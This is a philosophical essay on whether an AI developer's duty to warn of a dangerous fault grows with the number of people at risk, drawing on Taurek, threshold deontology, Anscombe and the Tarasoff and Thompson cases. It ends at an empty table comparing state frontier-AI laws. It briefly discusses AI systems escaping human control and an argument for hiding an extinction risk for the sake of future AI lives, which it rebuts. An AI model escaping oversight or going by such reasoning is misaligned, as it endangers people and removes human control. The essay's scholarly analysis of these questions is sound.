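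Taurek's answer, which Sanders takes from a 1980 discussion, was that when everyone stands to lose the same, a rescuer isn't free to look for some other way of deciding. She needs a fair procedure, and a coin toss is fair because it takes each person's loss equally seriously. Sanders replies that this defeats his own argument only if concern for each person's loss must rule out thinking that people are worth saving because they are people. Taurek said he didn't think of people that way, but he gave others no reason to stop doing so.

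This is a fair criticism, though Sanders admits that it leaves a "war of intuitions". It also applies to small numbers, since two people are more valuable than one. Sanders thinks that numbers are always relevant. For readers who agree with Taurek about five against one, he suggests a compromise in which equal concern might outweigh the loss of a few people but not a loss above some threshold.

The compromise is coherent, but it needn't involve a change in kind. Suppose being fair to the astronaut matters as much as saving a hundred people. Saving the planet then takes priority if it has more than a hundred inhabitants, but the hundred-and-first counts for no more than any of the others. Someone who thinks people count for nothing below the threshold and a great deal above it would have to explain what the extra person changes.

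Sanders reports in a footnote that Taurek suggested a different version of the case. There are ten billion planets, each with a civilisation like ours, and the choice is between killing one person on Earth and killing one person on each of those planets. The second option still kills ten billion people, but every civilisation survives. Most people would probably still spare the ten billion, but their deaths no longer feel like the end of a world. So part of the horror in Sanders's version may come from the destruction of a society rather than the number of deaths.

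If the risks in the billions case are independent, it resembles Taurek's version more than Sanders's, because human life would go on.

### An engineer who has promised to keep quiet

A threshold could also apply to the duties that a warning would break. In September 2026 a safety researcher leaving Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Anyone can state a general fear like this, but an employee who knows of a particular fault may have promised not to reveal it.

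Deontologists hold that some acts, such as breaking a promise or torturing someone, are wrong even when they would produce the best results. This view is difficult to defend when it would allow a catastrophe. An absolutist would forbid torturing one innocent person even if that were the only way to find a hidden nuclear bomb and save a million people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* quotes Kant's remark that it would be better for the whole people to perish than for injustice to be done.

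Threshold deontologists are less strict. In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Larry Alexander describes the legal philosopher Michael Moore's version, which forbids torturing an innocent person to save two or three others from death but makes it permissible, and perhaps even obligatory, if it would save enough people. A simple version of the view applies the same threshold to every duty, while a sliding scale sets a higher threshold for graver wrongs.

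Only the sliding scale makes sense for promises. Cook (2017) points out in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* that most people would allow a lie, but not a murder, to save a few lives. Breaking a confidence is usually much closer to lying than to murder.

Suppose an engineer has signed an agreement to keep her company's test results secret. She finds a dangerous fault, her managers refuse to publish it, and she can warn people only by breaking the agreement. If the fault is certain to kill one user, surely she may warn people. In *Tarasoff*, the court put one person's safety above even a patient's confidentiality, which deserves more protection than a company's wish to hide its test results.

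If the risk is one in a thousand, the number of people might matter. Suppose the engineer's promise to keep quiet stops binding her once she expects silence to lead to at least one death. She must then keep quiet when one person is at risk, but she may speak when 1,000 people are. This threshold is invented, and many people would set it lower, but she would pass any plausible threshold long before billions of people were in danger. If there is a change in kind here, it happens somewhere between one user and perhaps a few hundred, and adding more people after that does not strengthen her permission to speak.

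The company has a weaker excuse. If a developer has promised a business partner not to reveal the fault, it did so at the expense of people who had no say in the matter. That promise can't cancel what the developer already owes its users. Otherwise any company could weaken its duty to warn by signing a secrecy agreement with its own supplier. The engineer can argue similarly that her promise doesn't cancel her duty, since her employer had no right to ask her to help hide a danger it had created.

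A confidence can also protect innocent people. Suppose the only convincing evidence of the fault is in the medical records of patients who shared them in confidence. The patients' claims don't disappear when the threshold is crossed. Cook argues that someone who wrongs an innocent person to prevent a catastrophe should still apologise and make amends, even if the act was right overall. The engineer should therefore remove the patients' names if she can, and tell them what she has done.

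Above the threshold, breaking her promise is no longer wrong, but she could still lose her career, or her savings in a lawsuit. In Pummer's terms, those losses may permit her to stay silent even after her promise no longer requires it. Speaking can therefore become permissible at a lower number than the one at which it becomes a duty.

### Where does the threshold come from?

Anthony Ellis raised the best-known objection to thresholds in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992). Cook explains it with a case in which terrorists will blow up a plane carrying 400 people unless you murder someone. Murdering one person to save one other is wrong, but a threshold deontologist will probably say that murdering one to save all 400 is right. The verdict must therefore change somewhere between one and 400. Ellis thinks no deontologist can say where without being arbitrary, because murder is wrong whatever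 its results, while the reason to save the passengers depends entirely on results, so there is no common scale for comparing them.

*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) describes a similar worry of Alexander's, that the theory's defenders, desperate to avoid counterexamples, have simply added thresholds from outside. Ellis's complaint is that nothing in the theory explains why there should be a threshold at all. This is more troubling than vagueness about where the threshold lies, since heaps of sand exist even though nobody can say how many grains make one.

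Cook replies that a threshold is a range, not a point. In his illustration, murdering one person is wrong if it would save fewer than 50, optional if between 50 and 100, and obligatory if more. He would find the limits by consulting people's moral intuitions, which become less certain as the considerations on each side near equal weight.

This describes ordinary moral thinking quite well, but it replaces one jump with two. Murder becomes optional when the group reaches 50 people and obligatory when it reaches 101. Relying on intuitions is also risky when the numbers are too large for people to grasp.

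A more promising reply is that the verdict can change suddenly when the reasons change only slightly, just as one more gram can tip a pair of scales. If the engineer's promise has the same weight as one expected death, the reasons for speaking fall just short of outweighing it when 999 users are at risk and just outweigh it when 1,001 are, so a mistake in either case would be small.

This also helps with a puzzle of Alexander's. Suppose exactly 999 users are at risk, so the engineer must keep her promise. She could give the faulty product to one more person, which would raise the expected deaths to one and permit her to warn all 1,000. No one would approve of this. If she is weighing reasons, the extra user strengthens the case for speaking by only a thousandth of an expected death, and she would have to endanger someone to add it. She could also refuse to count anyone she endangers in order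 to reach the threshold.

But threshold deontologists who accept this reply give up the change in kind, because they are now weighing a promise against lives, as they would weigh a small number of lives against a larger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suspicion that the sliding scale is just consequentialism with extra weight for the wrongs one commits oneself. The concession seems reasonable, because a threshold that is only a balancing point is easy to defend and avoids the still unexplained claim that morality starts to work differently at a certain number.

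The balancing point has a practical advantage. If only consequences matter beyond the threshold, the engineer could apparently do whatever prevents the most deaths, such as framing an innocent manager to get the company closed. On the sliding scale, being allowed to break her promise wouldn't also allow her to frame anyone, because framing an innocent person is a graver wrong with a higher threshold.

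None of this will persuade someone who refuses to add up claims. On that view, the engineer's promise gives way only if a single user's claim is strong enough to override it. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, discusses an argument by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that any plausible theory must let minor moral constraints give way when millions of people are in danger. Moreno replies, on behalf of those who refuse to add up claims, that many catastrophes are terrible for each victim, so each victim's claim may be strong enough by itself to override a minor constraint. That is a good reply if each victim faces certain death, but it doesn't help when each of 8 billion people faces a small risk. Moreno also concedes that it is very counterintuitive to deny that 10,000 fatal car accidents are worse than one.

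### A war that kills everyone

Extinction is a better candidate for a difference in kind. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars is much greater.

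In a population of 8 billion, the war with survivors kills 7.92 billion people, and killing everyone adds 80 million deaths. If only these deaths matter, the difference between peace and the lesser war is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars. But 80 million survivors could rebuild, and their descendants might live for a very long time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that there could be 10^16 future lives, more than a million times the number of people alive now. Someone who adds those lives to the total will agree with Parfit that the difference between the two wars is greater.

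Contractualists can't easily do this, because the individualist restriction excludes objections based on totals. Everyone alive has strong objections to a war or an AI system that would kill them. They would lose the rest of their lives and might die painfully, and some would first watch their children die. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) that, for a contractualist, causing extinction is wrong because of such effects on existing people. On this account, the people who die in the war that kills everyone have much the same complaints as those who die in the other war.

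Many people will feel that this leaves something out. An extension of Sanders's distinction can explain why. Besides the loss to each person who dies and the loss of each of those people, there is the loss of humanity itself, with its languages, its sciences and everything it might still have done. Frick has argued elsewhere that humanity is valuable in itself and that trying to preserve it is the right response to that value. This view gives people a reason to prevent extinction without requiring them to create as many happy people as possible.

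If Frick is right, a threat to everyone differs in kind from a threat to one person because it threatens the survival of humanity, not because of the number of people in danger. A fault that would kill 7.92 billion people and spare 80 million doesn't threaten humanity's survival. A fault that endangered only a thousand people would threaten it if they were the only people left after a disaster.

The loss of humanity also gives no one in particular a claim to a warning. A user can demand to know about a fault because it may kill her. She may also care deeply about Bach and mathematics, and mind that nobody will be left to enjoy them, but that is a small part of what she stands to lose. The value of humanity gives the developer a reason to prevent extinction by any acceptable means. If a few engineers removed the danger in secret, they would satisfy this reason without telling anyone else.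 The people who had been in danger could still complain that the developer had risked their lives without telling them.

The value of humanity may, however, affect how much the developer must sacrifice, which competing claims the duty overrides and how serious a failure to warn would be. A company that could prevent extinction only by publishing its secrets would have a reason to do so that doesn't depend on adding up anyone's claims. This matters most when the danger is shared, because Curran's argument discounts individual claims, whereas the end of humanity is a single loss. The importance of that loss still has to be weighed against the small chance of preventing it, and philosophers don't agree on how to do that.

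### Could people who may never exist claim a warning?

It is hard to see how future people could have a claim to be warned of extinction. If the developer keeps quiet and everyone dies, the people who would have lived later never exist, so none of them has lost anything. If humanity survives, they do exist, so they can't complain that the developer prevented them from existing. If future people did have claims, the 8 billion people alive today would be a small share of those with claims.

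This differs from Zameska's example of the box that might contain a person. Whether the box contains somebody doesn't depend on whether anyone destroys it. With extinction, whether the claimants will exist depends on whether the disaster happens.

Future people can have claims if they will exist and the fault will hurt them. Suppose a developer learns that its software, which controls a dam, will fail in 2110. People born in 2090 may live below the dam. They can't read a notice today, but the developer can fix the software or make sure the warning reaches whoever runs the dam in 2110. Their distance in time doesn't seem to weaken their claims, any more than living on another continent would.

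Parfit's non-identity problem complicates even this case. A public warning might change where people live and work, and so whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, different people would have been born. Someone whom the dam kills in 2110 might then exist only because the developer stayed silent. If her life was worth living, she can't say that a warning would have made her better off. Many philosophers think she can still complain, perhaps because the developer failed to respect whoever would live below the dam. Otherwise a developer could escape future victims' complaints if hiding the danger also changed who was born.

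Moreno points out that an agreement like the one between Taurek's islanders doesn't work across generations. People alive today already know that they aren't among the trillions who may come later, so a policy of putting the larger number first would work against them. It is also unclear what it would mean for someone who doesn't yet exist to have had an equal chance of being born in any century. A contractualist can imagine an agreement between all generations, but it would have to include people who will exist only if the others choose to protect them.

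### What people think about extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction about what most people would think. In a preliminary American study with 183 participants, 78 per cent called human extinction bad, and on average participants felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it. In the main experiments, the researchers asked whether extinction is *uniquely* bad.

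Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 so that recovery would seem more plausible. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying. They counted anyone who chose the latter as finding extinction uniquely bad.

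Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth told them that the survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers ran the experiment with 1,251 British participants and repeated it with 855 Americans. They also gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

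| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit predicted, most participants saw killing the first 80 per cent of people as a greater change than killing the rest. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims' immediate suffering and neglect the long-term consequences. The results for zebras and the reminder fit this explanation in both countries. The sterilisation result is less certain, because its difference from the basic question was not statistically significant among the Americans.

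The researchers suggest that people who thought more carefully might agree with Parfit. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But in the reminder, the researchers told people to consider the long term and explained that extinction would leave humanity with no future, which may have hinted at the expected answer. Even so, only half of the British participants and fewer of the Americans gave that answer. The others may have understood that the future would be lost but thought, like many contractualists, that this was not a loss to anyone.

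The experiments also did not ask about warnings. Someone could think that the deaths of 80 per cent of humanity would be so terrible that any developer must accept almost any sacrifice to warn of them. Whether extinction is worse would then make no practical difference to the duty.

### When enormous totals favour silence

Large totals can also justify keeping quiet. Suppose that a developer's system has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, which means 80 million expected deaths, and that a warning would lead governments to ban it. The developer believes that AI systems could enjoy 10^16 happy lives, whether or not humans survive, and that silence makes this future more likely by one in ten million. If an AI's life counts as much as a human's, silence adds

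10^16 × 1/10,000,000 = 1 billion

expected happy lives, over twelve times the expected number of human deaths. Someone who simply adds up lives could conclude that the developer ought to hide the danger.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that this kind of reasoning is a real threat. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being and give no priority to humans as such. If AI systems could be far happier than humans, the total might be greatest in a future full of AI systems and without humans. The essay notes that Bostrom and Carl Shulman have discussed a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans keep the rest. It warns that people who care about an enormous future total may accept a risk of human extinction to get it, though it doesn't accuse particular employees of wanting humans to die out.

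A utilitarian can answer that this is a poor argument for building dangerous AI. A system that escapes human control will pursue whatever goals it has, and there is no reason to expect those goals to include anyone's happiness, even its own. Nobody knows whether AI systems can be happy. For now, a utilitarian has strong reasons to keep humans alive and in control, and many people with utilitarian sympathies work on preventing extinction for this reason. The essay's evidence about employees is also thin, relying heavily on personal ties between company leaders and the effective altruism movement, and on one researcher's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept extinction if morally superior AI replaced humans.

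This reply makes the danger less likely, but it depends on the facts. If a developer became confident that its systems were happy and would stay that way, the same adding up that once required it to warn people could require it to stay silent. The essay favors Eigenism, which holds that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. That protects humans from replacement by AI, but it could also let a developer care less about distant strangers whom its product endangers. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that, under Eigenism, if many copies of someone are already suffering, creating vast numbers more is hardly bad at all.

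A developer can reject the argument for silence without relying on Eigenism. The 8 billion people alive have claims to know about a danger to their lives, and beings who will never exist unless the developer succeeds have no competing claim to be created. Someone can add up the claims of everyone in danger without adding the happiness of everyone who might one day exist. To justify its silence, the developer would then have to show that it protected somebody with a claim, which a forecast of 10^16 happy lives doesn't show.

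## Does silence towards billions wrong people once or billions of times?

Suppose the developer had no excuse for its silence, because the notice would have been cheap and hurt nobody, and it kept quiet only to protect its sales. Its silence was then wrong in both the one-person case and the billions case, whether or not the duty to warn grows stronger with numbers. It could still be a much more serious wrong in the billions case.

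### How bad is it to break a duty?

A more serious wrong calls for more guilt and blame, and perhaps more punishment. Hurka's *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* compares two ways of measuring seriousness. On the absolute strength view, a wrong's seriousness depends only on the strength of the duty broken. On the gap view, it depends on how far that duty outweighed the reasons for breaking it.

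Suppose one user's claim can require the developer to give up as much as $10,000, and the developer stays silent to save $9,999. On the absolute strength view, this is as bad as staying silent to save $10. On the gap view, it is barely wrong, because the developer would have been allowed to stay silent if warning the user had cost a dollar or so more.

Hurka favours the gap view for failures to do good. Someone who ought to save ten people from drowning, but saves only six to avoid missing a television show, has done less wrong than someone who saves nobody. He gives the gap less weight when someone steals or kills. Stealing money to pay a debt is hardly better than any other theft, even though paying debts is a duty. A developer that hides its own fault is more like the thief than the lazy rescuer, so giving the money it saved to charity would do little to excuse it.

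Whether silence counts as one wrong or as billions doesn't settle whether it is more serious when more people are threatened. If duties to different people don't combine, a developer that fails to warn billions breaks no stronger duty than one that fails to warn a single person, though it may break 8 billion duties instead of one.

### Anscombe's question

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Who is Wronged?* (1967) is a short reply to Philippa Foot, who thought it obvious that the scarce drug in her example should go to the five patients rather than the one. Anscombe imagined herself as the doctor and asked which of the five she would wrong by saving the one.

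Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, quotes her argument. No patient can say the doctor owed him the drug, because if one can say it, all can, and there isn't enough for everybody. Each can claim only that the drug should go to him "rather than be wasted". If the drug saved someone else who needed it, it wasn't wasted, so he has no complaint.

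In Pummer's version of the argument, saving the one instead of the five isn't wrong, because it wrongs nobody and an act can be wrong only if it wrongs somebody. A critic might say that saving five is better whether or not anyone has a complaint. Munoz-Dardé replies that this would give the doctor a reason other people could understand for choosing the five, but that nobody has shown why it should create a duty to do so.

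This defence works only for a doctor who uses the drug. If it goes unused, Anscombe writes, "all can reproach me", and a silent developer is in the same position. The developer can't defend its silence by saying that it protected sales, because Anscombe's defence requires that the help went to someone who needed it to stay alive. A doctor who kept the drug back to sell to a collector couldn't use the defence either, but she would at least not have made her patients ill, whereas the developer created the danger it is hiding.

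The users also have a stronger claim than the patients. Munoz-Dardé distinguishes a duty to save from a duty to save *you*. The doctor has a duty to save, but no duty to save any particular patient, because she can't save them all. But one public notice can serve everyone, so each of the 8 billion users can claim that the developer owed them a warning.

Anscombe's reasoning also implies that a person can wrong more people than she harms. Suppose nine patients need a drug that can save only one, and the doctor lets it expire. All nine can reproach her, although eight would have died even if she had used it.

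### Can a duty to everyone be a duty to anyone?

Someone might object that a duty owed to everyone is owed to no one in particular. A tax evader cheats the public, but he doesn't owe his neighbour a personal apology. If warning all of humanity is a public duty of the same kind, a developer that stays silent wrongs a user who is the only person in danger, but wrongs no individual when billions are in danger.

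Jay Wallace, whose contractualist case for saving the greater number came up earlier, rejects this view of morality. He holds that every moral obligation links an agent to particular people who have claims against her. A promise is the clearest example, but the link doesn't depend on a promise or a shared social life, he says in the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019). You owe it to strangers on the pavement not to block their way, and people today owe it to future people not to leave them an uninhabitable planet. When the pavement is crowded, you owe this to more people without owing it any less to each.

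The philosopher Michael Thompson describes wronging as a relation between two people, as in "X wronged Y by not doing A". One omission can therefore wrong many people. A teacher who skips one evening's marking wrongs all thirty of her pupils. Likewise, the developer has wronged 8 billion people by failing to post one notice.

This way of counting depends on whom the developer owes the duty to. *The moral nexus, by R. Jay Wallace* (Lewis, 2019) contrasts Wallace with Stephen Darwall, who holds that I owe it to every member of the moral community not to tread on your foot. On Darwall's view, the developer would owe the lone user's warning to all of us, so counting the people it owes the duty to would give the same answer whether the threat was to one user or to billions. Wallace's view makes better sense of why you are the one who can forgive me for treading on your foot. Other people may blame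 me, but on Wallace's view they do so by taking up your standpoint.

In a review of Wallace's book *The Moral Nexus*, Kumar (2020) doubts that all wrongs have victims. Rich people who do nothing about poverty act wrongly, but they are morally free to choose whom to help and how, so it is hard to say whom they have wronged. Wallace answers that every poor person has a claim that the rich contribute their fair share, but not a claim to receive the help herself. Kumar finds this implausible and thinks we can hold people to account for acting wrongly even when they have wronged no one.

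He may be right about charity, but the developer doesn't face that choice. When a user asks, "Why was I not told?", the developer can't answer that it told someone else, that telling her would have left another person unwarned, or that there were too many people to tell. The lone user in the one-person case would ask the same question, and neither user needs to mention anyone else to ask it.

### Is a warning like a rescue or like a policy?

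Munoz-Dardé thinks that an individual who can save either one stranger or two may choose either. She accepts that governments often have a duty to help the larger group, but denies that its size is the reason. Suppose a disease kills one teenager in a hundred million, and finding a cure would take all the money now spent on education, the arts and the humanities. Few people think we must spend it. She explains this by saying that anyone can reasonably demand only a limited share of common resources, even to stay alive. Likewise, if we must choose between protecting a billion people from a fatal disease and prolonging one child's life, she thinks meeting the child's claim would take too much from everyone else.

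Some of a developer's decisions resemble such policies. When it decides how many engineers to keep on call, or how small a risk deserves an alarm, it divides limited staff and attention among its users, and no user can demand all of it. Giving a single notice about a known fault is more like a private duty, because a notice isn't scarce, and Munoz-Dardé warns against treating one person's ability to help as a scarce common resource.

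Her explanation of the policy cases also seems incomplete. Suppose a rescuer can press one of two buttons without any sacrifice, but not both. One saves one person and the other saves a billion. The lone person isn't asking for an unreasonable share of anything, yet it would still seem monstrous to save him instead of the billion. Munoz-Dardé suspects that people bring assumptions about real emergencies into such cases. If one miner is trapped in one cave and a hundred in another, rescuers may go to the hundred because they are more likely to get somebody out alive. But that reason can't explain the judgement about the buttons, which always work.

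### Three ways to measure the wrong

We could judge how serious the developer's silence is by the strongest complaint any one person has, the number of people it wrongs, or the total harm.

| Measure | One-person case | Billions case |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single complaint | Nobody told me of a one-in-a-thousand risk to my life | The same |
| People wronged | 1 | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths | 0.001 | 8 million |

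By the first measure, the worst single complaint, the two silences are equally grave. If we judge by results instead of risks, silence towards billions is worse because somebody will almost certainly die, but eight deaths are then as grave as 8 million. C. S. Lewis reached a similar extreme when discussing toothache, concluding that the universe can never contain more suffering than one person can suffer. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, thinks this goes too far, although he is sceptical about aggregation himself. The worst single complaint correctly describes what the developer did to each user, but it is a poor measure of everything the developer did because it leaves out nearly everyone.

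The other two measures both make the silence 8 billion times as grave in the billions case, so the running pair of cases can't help us choose between them. Suppose instead that everyone shares the same risk and that, by luck, nobody dies. The developer has still risked 8 billion lives without telling anyone, and all those people can complain, though someone who counts only actual deaths has nothing to object to.

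But counting the people wronged can exaggerate how bad the silence is. Suppose a fault gives each of 8 billion people a one in 8 billion chance of dying, so that it will kill one person on average. Hiding it isn't 8 billion times as bad as hiding a fault that is certain to kill one known user, because the wrong to each person is so slight. We have to weight the wrongs by their seriousness before adding them up, and the total will often be close to the expected harm. It can still differ if the developer also wrongs people in another way, such as by assuring them that it has found no faults.

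Mark Nelson charges that, for utilitarians, an offence is always against the general welfare and never against a particular person. In *Wronging for Utilitarians*, Chappell (2015) replies that utilitarians needn't believe that only total welfare matters. If they value each person's welfare separately, they can say both that the developer wronged each user and that 8 million deaths are worse than one.

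A follower of Taurek will ask for whom silence towards billions is worse, since nobody has suffered more than one wrong. Here the question has an answer, because the developer has committed all 8 billion wrongs, just as one woman has all fifty headaches in Parfit's example. Someone can refuse to add up different people's losses and still add up the wrongs one wrongdoer has committed. Nahmias (2017), answering a question about 8 million murders, argues that if an act is wrong, *n* such acts are more wrong, and perhaps *n* times worse. The fact that the developer has committed only one omission shouldn't reduce its blame, since it would be no more to blame if it had failed to send 8 billion separate messages.

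If we refuse to add up claims, the duty to warn need not grow stronger with the number of people, even if silence becomes a graver wrong that the developer has more reason to avoid. Silence wrongs a user only if her own claim was strong enough to require the notice. Suppose the limit is $10,000. If the notice costs $10,001, the developer may keep quiet and wrongs nobody, but if it costs $9,999, silence wrongs everyone on Earth. It is hard to believe that two dollars could make so much difference. The jump is smaller on the gap view, where each of the 8 billion wrongs is very slight, than on the absolute strength view, where each counts in full.

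### Blame, apology and compensation

If how serious a wrong is depends on the worst single complaint, the developer deserves the same blame in both cases. On the other two measures, it deserves far more blame in the case involving billions. In experiments, however, people sometimes assign less blame when there are more victims.

Konis, Haran and colleagues (2016), in *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, told 127 people about a dentist who goes fishing and postpones the appointments of patients in pain. On average, participants thought each patient should get at least $2,562 in compensation if there was one patient, $981 if there were three and $1,444 if there were ten. Three patients together would therefore receive only slightly more than one alone. Participants were also less willing to sue the dentist or suspend his licence when he had let down several patients.

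In another experiment, the researchers gave 81 students false test results and then admitted the deception. Students who thought everyone had been deceived judged the deception less immoral than those who thought they had been chosen for it. But the second group believed the researchers had picked them because of their personality scores, so they may have resented being singled out.

Konis and colleagues were following up a study in which people judged a fraud with three victims more severely than one with thirty. Kellogg School of Management's *The 'scope-severity paradox'* (2010) attributes that result to people responding more emotionally to individuals than to crowds. The pattern may hold outside the laboratory, since the Oxford Uehiro Centre reports that American juries have given lighter punishments to defendants who harmed more people.

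These experiments involved small numbers and fairly mild harms, so we can't infer from them how people would judge silence towards billions. But none of the three measures implies that a dentist deserves a lighter penalty for letting down more patients. So weak outrage on behalf of a huge crowd is poor evidence that the wrong was slight.

The developer should apologise to the people it wronged, and only they can forgive it. The lone user could forgive the developer completely, but each of the 8 billion can forgive only the wrong done to her, and no government can forgive it on her behalf. One public statement could apologise to everyone, just as one notice could have warned them. It should address the survivors too, because the developer hid a danger to their lives. If only actual harm mattered, the developer would owe no apology to anyone who escaped harm.

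Compensation depends more on harm. If the developer owes it only for deaths, the families of about 8 million people should receive it. If the developer also owes something for the wrong of not warning people, even $10 for each of 8 billion people would come to $80 billion.

The worst single complaint matters here as well, because a family's loss is no smaller when other families have also lost someone. If $1 million is the right payment for one death, it is the right payment for each of 8 million deaths, for a total of $8 trillion. No company could pay that, so the families would share whatever money the company had, and it would still owe each of them the rest.

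## How do law and company practice treat one person in danger and a whole public?

When a family sues over a death, an American court first asks whether the defendant had a duty to warn anybody. Californian judges found such a duty when a patient threatened one woman, but not when a young offender threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. Recent state laws on AI seem to put more weight on threats to the public, because many of their requirements cover only risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people. Judges and legislators can be wrong, so none of this proves what a developer morally owes. But they had to give reasons or draw lines, and some of these fit the philosophers' theories better than others.

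### Tatiana Tarasoff

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. According to her parents, he didn't name her, but it was easy to tell who he meant. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They let him go because he seemed rational, and the head of psychiatry ordered that nobody try again to detain him. Two months later Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned.

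Her parents' lawsuit led to the California Supreme Court's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Justice Tobriner, writing for the majority, based the exception to the common law's rule about strangers on the relationship between therapist and patient. Under the ruling, a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim. That may mean warning the victim or telling the police.

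Professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. Tobriner replied that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. He made a pairwise comparison, weighing the patient's uncertain loss against the danger to the victim's life. But if most predictions are false alarms, several patients lose some privacy for every life a warning saves, and a complete defence of the decision has to explain why those losses together don't outweigh a death. Limited aggregation explains this easily, because hardly anyone would let a stranger die to keep a therapist's notes private. An additive view gives the same answer unless false alarms are extremely common. The decision is therefore not evidence for one theory over the other, but it did allow one person's claim to override a serious duty of confidentiality.

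### Some child in the neighbourhood

Four years later, the Supreme Court of California decided *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). James F., a juvenile offender, had spent eighteen months in custody. According to the complaint, county officials knew he had threatened to kill a young child from his neighbourhood if they released him. They sent him home to his mother on temporary leave without telling her, the police or the neighbours about the threat. Within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away.

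The judges held, by five votes to two, that the county had no duty to warn anyone. Justice Richardson wrote that the boy was one of a "large amorphous public group of potential targets" rather than an identifiable target. California had about 315,000 people on probation in a year and some 18,000 staff in its probation departments. Richardson argued that if officials had to warn the public about everyone with a violent past who had made a general threat, the number of warnings would weaken each one. The judge also wrote that parents already locked their doors and told their children to beware of strangers, that warnings would stigmatise the people released, and that the police would have no duty to act on the warnings they received.

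Almost all these reasons concern the usefulness and cost of a warning. Richardson worried about the number of warnings, not the number of people in danger. He never suggested that a danger to many people matters less than a danger to one, or that their claims can't be added together. A notice to 8 billion people about one fault is a single warning, so it wouldn't get lost among thousands of others. His argument would apply better to a developer that sent the whole world a warning every week.

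The case also differs from the running pair because it doesn't hold each person's risk fixed. James threatened to kill one child. If 200 children had lived nearby and he had been certain to kill one of them, each would have faced a risk of one in 200. The expected number of deaths would have been one, the same as if Poddar had been certain to kill Tarasoff. The two decisions therefore contrast a danger concentrated on one person with a similar danger spread over a group.

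On an ex ante view, each child's claim was far weaker than Tarasoff's. But each child's risk of one in 200 was five times the risk in the running pair, where one user's claim is enough to require a cheap notice. An ex ante theorist could excuse the county only if warning the families would have been expensive or useless.

Tobriner dissented. He thought officials had to protect the victim even if nobody could identify him in advance, though this affected how they should do it. A doctor must warn a patient whose medicine makes driving dangerous, and it would be absurd to limit this duty to cases where the doctor could identify the pedestrians at risk. If a notice to the whole neighbourhood was impractical, officials could at least have warned James's mother, who might have kept him away from small children. The majority dismissed this as conjecture. Tobriner's argument is more convincing, since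 warning her would have taken one conversation and few of the objections to mass warnings applied.

The majority also judged warnings only by the precautions people might take. But a warning also lets people object, and the parents might have asked the county to send James somewhere else. If an AI system threatens everyone, locking the door won't help, and objecting to the developer or the government may be the main thing a warning makes possible. Judged only by precautions, every such warning would seem useless.

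Even the majority allowed for duties to larger groups. Richardson wrote that officials may be liable if they fail to warn a "readily identifiable victim or group of victims" whom a warning can effectively reach. A company with a customer list can identify its customers and write to them within minutes. If a fault endangers everyone on Earth, the group clearly includes everyone.

Richardson contrasted the case with *Johnson v. State of California* (1968), in which officials placed a violent youth in a foster home without telling the foster mother, whom he attacked. The *Johnson* court held that people who create a danger must warn those who can't readily discover it. Richardson thought the county had not endangered the murdered boy so directly. A developer whose own product is faulty is much closer to the officials in *Johnson*. By that principle, it would owe a warning to the lone user and,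 for the same reason, to each of 8 billion users.

Each victim could then sue for her own loss. The company would pay more in total for harming more people, although no individual's claim would be stronger. This resembles the view that the developer owes the same duty to more people.

### More than fifty people

Unlike the judges, legislators have quantified danger. Three American states have passed laws on "frontier" models, which developers train with more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws are the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, as amended (New York State Senate, 2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315.

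Their definitions of "catastrophic risk" are virtually identical, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

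The laws differ mainly in how quickly a developer must report a "critical safety incident". The Californian deadlines come from a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
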